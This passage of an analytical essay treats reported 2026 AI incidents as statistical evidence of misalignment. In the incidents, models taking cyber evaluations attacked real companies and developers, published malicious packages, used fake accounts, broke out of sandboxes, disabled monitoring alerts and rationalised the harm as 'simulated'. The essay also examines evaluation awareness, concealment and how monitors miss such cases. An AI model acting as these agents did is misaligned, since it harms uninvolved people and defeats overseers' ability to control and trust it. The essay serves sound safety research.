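The table treats b as known, which it rarely is. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.003, and s is still 0.0002. A well-meaning system with the higher rate would produce 30 failures on average, so the ratio for 30 failures falls from 2.36 to about 1.08. An excess of failures is evidence of misalignment only to the extent that we can rule out a higher rate of honest error.

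The formula also requires the exact number of failures. "At least one failure occurred" is much weaker evidence than "22 failures occurred", and it gets weaker as the number of runs grows. With the same illustrative rates, the ratio for at least one failure is 1.09 after 100 runs and 1.03 after 1,000. After 10,000 runs it is 1 to eight decimal places, because both kinds of system are practically certain to have failed at least once. When a company runs its models millions of times, a report that one of them did something alarming may therefore be no evidence of misalignment.

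A large n makes a single failure uninformative only when b is large enough that honest errors would be expected in n runs. Suppose b is one in a million and s is one in 100,000. The ratio for at least one failure in 10,000 runs is then about 10. A well-meaning system would probably have completed all those runs without such a failure.

### Failures that somebody went looking for

Most people hear only about the AI failures that somebody found and chose to publish, not the full record of runs. Both steps affect how strong the failures are as evidence.

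Anthropic found the Claude incidents by reviewing its old cybersecurity evaluations. It began the review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Without the review, the public count of Claude incidents would have stayed at zero, even though the models would have behaved the same way. Known incidents therefore rose that July partly because people searched more, and a fair estimate of the failure rate has to include every run the searchers reviewed.

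Sometimes people examine runs only when an alarm goes off. Suppose an investigator hears about a batch of 100 runs only if at least one of them contained a failure. With the illustrative rates above, finding exactly one failure has a ratio of 1.08 if the batch was chosen at random, but 0.99 if it reached the investigator because of a failure. In the second case, the investigator already knew that the batch contained at least one failure, and learns only that there was no second one.

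The number of known failures also depends on what organizations disclose. On the day the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident of its own, OpenAI announced another case, found by Irregular, a company that tests its models. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models had been given internet access by mistake and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had already said of Anthropic's announcement that this was "turning into something of a pattern". He was right, but each announcement also gave other organizations a reason to search their records and publish what they found.

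Readers who don't know what share of failures becomes public can overestimate or underestimate the evidence for misalignment. Suppose one failure in ten becomes public, whatever its cause, and a reader hears of three failures from the 10,000 runs. The expected number of reports is 2 if the system is well-meaning and 2.2 if it is misaligned, so the likelihood ratio for misalignment is 1.1³ × e^(−0.2), or about 1.09. A reader who ignores the runs without failure gets 1.33. A reader who assumes that every failure becomes public gets 0.18, which would be fairly strong evidence that the system is well-meaning.

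The filter may also favor failures that look deceitful, because journalists would rather cover a deceitful agent than one that mistyped a file path. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, but its headline left out the count and mentioned only the rogue agents and "a heap of deception". If newspapers mostly cover failures that look deceitful, they will also cover honest errors that look deceitful. So if nearly every AI failure in the news involves deception, that is stronger evidence about what editors choose to cover than about how AI fails.

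### The counts from 2026

BTW Media rightly objects to treating Anthropic's six failures in 141,006 runs as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and opportunity. The 141,006 runs were ones in which the model *could* have obtained internet access, and all the incidents happened in exercises built by a single partner. If, for illustration, only 1,000 of the runs had both an open connection and a target the model could not reach as intended, the rate among those would be six in a thousand. Four of the six failures were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so the six are not separate pieces of evidence. The review shows that such failures happen and how, but it gives little basis for estimating a rate.

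The first search was also incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

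The figure of 481 million is too large to use as n in the formula, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, and a web address in a transcript doesn't mean that the model could reach the site. The search does make it unlikely that severe incidents of this type are common in Anthropic's records, provided that the scan would have caught them. Finding all four known incidents again is only a modest test of that, because a scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what the four looked like.

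AI reviewers can also miss serious cases when they accept the reasoning in a model's chain of thought. Anthropic ran a separate monitor on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. A count that relies on AI reviewers may therefore tend to miss the failures that the model had justified to itself.

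AISI's numbers are much smaller but easier to use, because AISI ran one challenge 122 times and reviewed every run. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 failed in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of its 35, which leaves no failures in the 44 runs of the other five models.

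Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its runs and all the other models together in about 1%, on the same challenge and with the same open internet connection, so the overall rate of 8% describes none of the models well. At the others' rate, Mythos 5's 43 runs would have produced about half a failure on average instead of nine, which is good evidence that it behaves differently from them. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to misalignment. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended limits, and some later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the nine failures were not independent.

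The lack of failures in the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, zero failures in 44 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that fails in 28% of its runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing nine without a failure.

AISI examined these runs because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation that set off the alert may have been unusually bad, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate across AISI's other evaluations. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

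OpenAI's figures concern a different kind of failure and cover the use of coding agents inside the company. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. None had triggered an alert at the highest severity, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 had triggered a moderate one. Many of those 1,000 came from employees who were deliberately provoking the system, so the figure is not a count of natural failures.

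The monitor raised no alerts of the highest severity. If we assume 20 million runs, the rule of three puts the rate of such alerts below about one in 6.7 million. The rate of scheming could be higher, because the monitor could miss cases. If it would recognize only one case in a hundred, the limit on scheming is about one in 67,000. OpenAI said that the monitor had caught everything employees reported on their own. This is reassuring about failures that people notice, but a schemer would try not to be noticed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* later reported that outside reviewers had found gaps in the system, so the absence of highest-severity alerts should count for somewhat less.

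Some reports of no failures omit the number of runs. METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This should lower the probability of misalignment a little, but we can't estimate by how much without knowing the number of runs and the opportunities for such hacking they offered.

### Clean records from systems that conceal

If a failure raises the probability that a system is misaligned, a run without failure has to lower it, even though a misaligned system that hides its failures would also produce a clean record. Some people conclude instead that clean runs are worthless as evidence, or even suspicious. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which named the principle, gives an old example of this reasoning. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that an evil life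 counted as proof of guilt and that a good life did too, because witches were said to try to appear especially virtuous. The principle rules this out, because a good life has to lower the probability of witchcraft if an evil life raises it.

The possibility of concealment does weaken the evidence from success, and we can work out by how much. Let c be the share of misaligned systems that would hide every extra failure their misalignment causes. Those systems look exactly like well-meaning ones, while the rest stay clean with a relative probability of e^(−sn). The ratio for a clean record is then

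**c + (1 − c) × e^(−sn)**

This ratio is never greater than 1. Suppose c is one half and, as in the table, sn is 2. The ratio is then 0.57, and a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 6%. Without concealment, the probability would have fallen to 1.5%. With concealment, further clean runs barely lower the probability, because the ratio can't fall below c, so in this example the probability can't fall below about 5.3%.

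This calculation should not reassure someone who worries mainly about concealment. The probability that the system is misaligned and conceals its failures starts at 5%, half of the initial 10% probability of misalignment. It rises to 5.2% after the clean record, because that record makes open misalignment less likely. The total probability of misalignment still falls, but most of what remains is concealed misalignment, which more runs of the same sort could not reveal.

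A clean record can raise the total probability of misalignment only if a misaligned system also hides its honest errors. In the earlier example, such an agent failed visibly in 0.0012 of its runs and a well-meaning agent in 0.002. A thousand runs without a visible failure are then about 2.2 times as likely from the misaligned agent, and a prior of 10% rises to 20%. Unlike the witch-hunters, anyone who uses this argument to call a spotless record suspicious must also accept an ordinary number of visible mistakes as a sign of good intentions. They also need a reliable estimate of b, since a spotless record may only mean that the system makes fewer honest errors than they thought.

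Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also hide failures. Anthropic warns that models may come to recognize evaluations and behave better in them. In that case, s would be lower in tests than in real use, and clean tests would be weaker evidence. The Claude incidents suggest that evaluation awareness can also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5, like the newer models, took severely harmful actions only when it described the situation as fake in some way, and Anthropic thinks this belief makes harmful actions more likely. If so, a clean run in such an exercise could be stronger evidence than a clean run in ordinary work.

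## Investigating a failure to tell the explanations apart

Counting failures can't distinguish misalignment from honest error, but investigators can change the situation and see whether the system's behavior changes. Suppose an agent attacked a real company because it believed the company was part of a simulation. If that was an honest error, correcting the belief should stop the attack, but an agent that will do almost anything to finish its task would often continue attacking.

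Researchers test such predictions by resampling. They cut off a recorded transcript shortly before the harmful act, edit the evidence in the model's context, and run the model from that point many times.

Suppose, for illustration, that after a correction of this kind a model with task-bound misalignment continues with probability 0.8 and a well-meaning model with probability 0.1. Suppose also that, ignoring goals beyond the task, the initial probability is 20% for task-bound misalignment and 80% for honest error. If the model continues, the joint probabilities are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for task-bound misalignment and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for honest error, so the probability of task-bound misalignment rises to 67%. If the model stops, they are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it falls to 5%. Continuing has a likelihood ratio of 8, which is as much evidence as about 22 independent failures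 with a ratio of 1.1 each.

Running the same edit 25 times measures how often this model continues from this point in this transcript. Once that rate is clear, further repeats add almost nothing, so the 25 runs should not be counted as 25 ratios of 8 and multiplied together. The repeats also can't improve the figures of 0.8 and 0.1, which are judgments about the general behavior of misaligned and well-meaning models.

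### Why Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic had several reasons to blame the test setup. Besides the misleading prompt and the realistic targets, the models had been instructed to attack something as part of the exercise. They had also written in their chains of thought that the systems they reached were simulated, a belief Anthropic called arguably reasonable. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that an internal research model, the newest of the three involved, had stopped its attack on its own after recognizing a real company.

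On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this reading because the models' statements alone could not establish what they believed. A confused model would write "this is a simulation", but so would a model making excuses to continue, so the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1 unless one of the two would write it much more often. To tell them apart, Anthropic needed evidence that did not depend on the models' own statements.

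### Mythos 5 and the signs of reality

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5, the model that published malicious software on PyPI, was simply bad at telling a real system from a simulated one. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said it was seeing signs of a real system for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

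This counts against lack of ability as the explanation, but not all of the gap is suspicious. The model had read a prompt saying that there was no internet access and the copies had not, so even a well-meaning model in its position should need more evidence to believe otherwise. But the model's view hardly changed as the signs accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions, which is harder to excuse.

Anthropic tested this more directly by resampling from two points, one where Mythos 5 was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. At the second point, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The added evidence also made no significant difference to its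 actions at the first point.

If a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The result therefore moves the ratio toward task-bound misalignment, as "continuing" does in the worked example, though probably by less than a factor of 8. The model refrained from attacking in more than half of the reruns at the second point, whatever the evidence, so it did not have an overriding drive to attack.

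Another edit moved the ratio back somewhat. Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. A model that was indifferent to harming real people would have uploaded it anyway. Mythos 5 seems to have been somewhat reluctant to attack real targets, but it convinced itself on very little evidence that a target was fake.

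Anthropic also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this message, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the message, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

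Momentum is hard to count as evidence for either explanation. An agent that stops following an instruction after three turns may be making an error of attention, like the email agent whose memory system dropped its owner's instruction. But here the instruction was still in the model's input, and a model that prioritizes its task over the rules might drift in the same way. Momentum also complicates resampling. A rerun starts partway through an attack, so the model may persist partly because of the transcript it was given.

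Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. An honestly confused model would normally become less sure that it was in a simulation as contrary evidence came in, so the trend favors rationalization. However, the figure rose back to about 40% after the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary. This suggests that the text of the model's earlier reasoning was sustaining its belief in the simulation, which fits a bias better than a deliberate pretense.

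When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when it was promised that the operators would not read the answer, and 13% of the time without that promise. Anthropic considers this effect small, but the innocent explanation does not easily account for it, because a model honestly reporting its belief has no reason to answer differently in private.

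The weakest evidence came from the model's activations. An Anthropic tool turns activations into short written descriptions. It produced descriptions along the lines of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its chain of thought that the environment was simulated. The tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, so this evidence should change the ratio only slightly.

Anthropic's search through its training records is relevant to both the prior and the ratio. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. This is an innocent explanation for the belief, but it doesn't explain why the model would treat harmful acts as acceptable in a simulation. Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

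Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. The one it released was trained without exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and Anthropic now says leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a branch of the model with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If the bias had been only a sensible response to a misleading prompt, this training should have barely reduced it. The experiment therefore supports the view that Mythos 5 had a faulty disposition that would also have affected its behavior in other situations.

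### Permission and luck in the other Claude incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different misunderstanding. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, 89% of the time the model said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had permission to access the company's systems. Anthropic then tested each belief. When it added a registration record showing that the business was several years old, the model acted against the company 67% of the time, compared with 69% without the record. A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

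Honest error predicts this pattern, so it lowers the probability of task-bound misalignment, as "stopping" does in the worked example. It doesn't completely clear the model, because Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. A person who broke into a company's systems without asking whether they had permission would be reckless even if the belief was sincere.

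The research model looked best in July, but closer study lowered its standing the most. Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the model did respond to the evidence that the company was real, but rarely. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off every time.

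Whether a 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions is alarming depends on how correlated the model's decisions are. If they are independent, the chance that it stops within 100 actions is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%, and within 500 actions it is about 94%. If they are strongly correlated, a model that fails to stop at first may never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the model's stopping in the original run is much weaker evidence of good dispositions than it seemed in July, since the model would usually have continued for longer.

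Another experiment favored the research model, which had gone looking for other targets after the machine it was supposed to attack shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. A model determined to get the flag by any means would not have given up so readily. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to quit, but the command failed because of a fault in the setup. It tried to quit seven more times while also breaking into a third party's machine. b may be much higher in an environment that offers no way out of an impossible task than in one that does.

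Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in any of the incidents, and no coordination or attempts to evade oversight. This lowers the probability of such goals, but only slightly. The experiments varied what the models knew about what was real, in scope and permitted, which helps to distinguish confusion from recklessness. But a model with secret aims might have behaved like a confused model or a reckless one in a hacking exercise unrelated to those aims.

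The incidents did change Anthropic's overall judgment. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Anthropic gave no probability for either label, so outsiders can't work out what likelihood ratio it had in mind.

### The British investigation

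*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious run in AISI's own incident with Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm. In its chain of thought, the model had called the people it targeted "personas". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a separate analysis published alongside AISI's in October, AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. The model therefore lacked the partial excuse of the models in Anthropic's own tests, which had been connected by accident.

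Long runs produce more text than a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the older part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have read just before the attack. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, 25 times for each number of edits.

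After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 12%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The experiment with 16 edits is the closest published match to the worked example, and its result is stronger evidence against the innocent explanation than anything in Anthropic's tests. The three runs in which the model broke an explicit ban are weaker evidence than they seem. The model obeyed the ban in the other 22 runs, and the ban appeared in a summary, where instructions don't usually appear, next to notes about an attack already under way. Confusion over the conflicting text could explain three failures in 25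 runs.

The momentum effect may explain why one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment while 16 edits had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, just before the model's next step. AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work and then let the model run for many turns. If this explanation is right, the position of a correction matters as much as its strength, and a test that places the correction badly will make honest models look worse than they are.

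Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, showed a gap between their answers and their actions. They often continued under conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They may have known this and gone ahead anyway, or the question may have drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The wording of the question also affected the result, since just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap when asked only whether the developer was real.

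Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 said that the developer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. The most common was that a file of instructions for AI assistants showed the whole project to be a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must be solvable, so the only remaining target must belong to it. The model also treated matching dates across independent websites as a sign of a careful simulation, although dates on the real internet would match too.

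All the invalid arguments the researchers saw Mythos 5 make supported the conclusion that it was in a simulation, which let the attack proceed. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, though how much several one-sided errors prove together is a separate question. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Claude models, so low ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that its reasoning was probably motivated by the aim of completing the task. An honest reasoner who had decided early on that it was in a simulation would also make one-sided errors, but would probably stop making them as the edits removed the basis for that belief.

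### Attack rates in a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model had a permitted target that earlier attempts had failed to reach, and could attack an uninvolved party instead. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to the uninvolved party, and the most common reason models gave when they did not complete an attack.

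| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
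| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 deserves less credit. It mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, since most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

If Mythos 5 again represents a misaligned system and Opus 5 a well-meaning one, the ratio here is about 60. One attack by an unfamiliar model would then raise a prior of 10% to 87%. The same comparison in Anthropic's simulated exercise gave only 23%. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different acts, so using a ratio from one setup to judge a failure in another could be badly wrong.

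Evaluation awareness can distort these rates in either direction. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognized the test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 1%, a tenth of its rate when it suspects nothing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues themselves say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

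The distortion can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. It might behave better if it thought real people were at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behavior in simulations as important evidence of misalignment. The models in the real incidents also said their targets were simulated, and OpenAI has reported that its models show simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that work is real.

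The problem did not go away with later models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The article also gives another example of how much the setup matters. In a new test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 21% of cases. It had attempted no escapes in Anthropic's September sandbox test, which used different scenarios.

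### Two motives still in dispute

In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, though stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive.

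Both motives serve the assigned test, so telling them apart would barely change the odds of task-bound misalignment versus honest error. It could matter more for judging whether the agents have goals beyond the task. Stolen answers help only on one test, but a system that tries to understand how people score it may be pursuing high scores in general. That is closer to the reward-seeking that Redwood Research warned could grow into secret aims. Researchers could test this by rerunning the agents with the answers already provided. Agents whose only goal was to pass should then stop investigating the scorer, though they might still check that the answers would be accepted.

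Anthropic built a simplified replica of the attack, in which the task had no honest solution. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and that version attacked in 38% of runs. The experiment shows that rewarding models for gaming their scores can lead to such an attack. It is weaker evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked, because Anthropic tested its own models on an easier version, and other kinds of training might have led to the same behavior.

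The motive is also unclear in a case OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which agents disabled monitoring alerts. An agent might disable an alert because it mistook the alert for a fault, because the alert interrupted its work, or because it wanted to avoid human attention. These correspond roughly to honest error, task-bound misalignment and goals beyond the task, and the act alone is compatible with all three.

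A useful experiment would give an agent the chance to disable an alert that does not interfere with its task. Suppose the priors are 80% for honest error, 15% for task-bound misalignment and 5% for goals beyond the task, and that the agent would disable the alert with probability 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 respectively. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.016, 0.0075 and 0.015, so if the agent disables the alert, the probability of goals beyond the task rises from 5% to about 39%. If it leaves the alert alone, that probability falls only to about 3.6%. An agent with such goals may suspect a trap and leave the alert alone, in which case 0.3 is too high and either result is weaker evidence.

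### Stated reasoning as testimony

A model's chain of thought and its answers to questions are accounts given by the system under investigation. They are useful to the extent that a misaligned model would have written something different from a well-meaning one.

Mythos 5 wrote at five points that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A model that does not care about the difference is more likely to write this than one that has honestly decided whether the environment is real. But the remarks are only modest evidence of indifference, because the model made them while working out technical steps and never when it was about to do something harmful.

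Models' answers to leading questions are poor evidence, as the confession in the Replit case suggested. Anthropic told the research model that it had accepted every sign of a simulation and explained away every sign of reality, then asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed in every answer. Its judgments in and out of context are better evidence of bias, because nobody had suggested an answer. The model judged 31% of the observations to be signs of reality in context, while separate copies judged 66% to be signs of reality out of context.

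Investigators still need testimony. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they had no clear way to verify the models' reasoning, but could not have understood the incident without it. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than resampling or readings of activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is reasonable given how mature each method is, but resampling has an important advantage here because it records what a model does after the evidence changes, and the model can't manipulate that result unless it recognizes the experiment.

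### The investigators' interests

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the July reading, under which the fault lay mainly in a test environment built by another company. Its September reading was less flattering to its own model, which makes it more credible, since a company only protecting its reputation would have been unlikely to publish it. This argument gives less support to the reassuring parts, such as the finding that no model had goals beyond the task. AISI also has an interest in how the failure is explained, because it had deliberately given the models internet access, and stressing the model's misalignment draws some attention away from that decision. However, AISI also wrote that better containment is essential.

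The two investigations are also less independent than they look. The two teams shared and discussed findings, and both relied on AI models to classify most of the results. AISI ran its simulations and classified the outcomes with Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested. Anthropic says that it could not check every classification by hand, and that it is most confident in comparisons between conditions. If a grader is consistently too lenient or too strict, the difference between edited and unedited runs will be more reliable than the absolute rates.

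An outside investigator could check the classifications against the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR access. METR published a long report on Anthropic in November, but it was about the speed of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

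METR's other work for Anthropic shows how an outside review can be limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. In METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not use the redacted evidence to estimate a likelihood ratio themselves. A similar redaction in the incident review would leave readers relying on METR's judgment of how a well-meaning model would have behaved.

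## Adding up many incidents

Few failures will get the scrutiny that Anthropic and AISI gave to Mythos 5. Most leave only a log, a complaint and an innocent explanation that nobody tests, so each is weak evidence at best. Many of them together might still be strong evidence. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 1%, the incidents are independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. After 49 incidents the ratios multiply to about 107, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into slightly better than even. After 80 they multiply to about 2,048, and the probability of misalignment passes 95%.

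Small errors in the ratio greatly change this sum, because they recur with every incident. If the true ratio is 1.02, the same 80 incidents raise the probability from 1% to only 4.7%, and if it is exactly 1, they don't raise it at all. The sum also leaves out the runs without failures. With the illustrative rates used earlier, a well-meaning system would produce 80 failures in 40,000 runs on average, and the formula for k failures in n runs gives a combined ratio of about 0.7 instead of 2,048.

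### Incidents that share a cause

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, describes how the agents influenced one another through a shared message board. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted "GO authorization arrived!" Others saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and refused. Failures can also be linked less directly. Two failures by the same model share its training, and failures by different models may share a faulty test environment.

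Statisticians who run surveys have a rough correction for this. If n observations each have variance v, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of n independent observations would have variance v/n. So the correlated observations are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. The table applies this to 50 incidents with a ratio of 1.1 each, using illustrative correlations.

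| Correlation r | Effective number of incidents | Joint ratio | Largest joint ratio for any number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 117 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, fifty incidents raise a 1% prior to about 1.5%, and five thousand would raise it hardly any further. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for likelihood ratios, so these figures show only roughly how large the problem is. The formula also needs the correlation that remains between incidents once we assume either that the model is misaligned or that it isn't. Similarity between failures should therefore weaken the evidence if it comes from something like a broken network setting that would have misled any model, but not if it comes from the model being misaligned.

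Incidents from new models and settings therefore add more evidence than further incidents from the same ones. Ten failures of one model in one test, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about 1.8 independent failures, while ten failures of different models in unrelated settings, with a correlation of 0.05, count as about 6.9.

### The ceiling from an unknown rate of honest error

Independent incidents can also fail to add up if another explanation predicts all of them equally well. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, gives an example in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards, supposedly by telepathy. By chance she should have been right one time in five, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of about 77. According to the report, she was right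 9,410 times. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, anyone who had not thought telepathy extremely unlikely beforehand should now give it a probability that begins with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes still did not believe it, because there were other explanations. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out the days when Stewart did badly. She might have used a small mirror unnoticed, or somebody might have faked the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the accidental ones. Any of them could produce 9,410 hits about as easily as telepathy could, and he thought each was more likely than telepathy before seeing the results.

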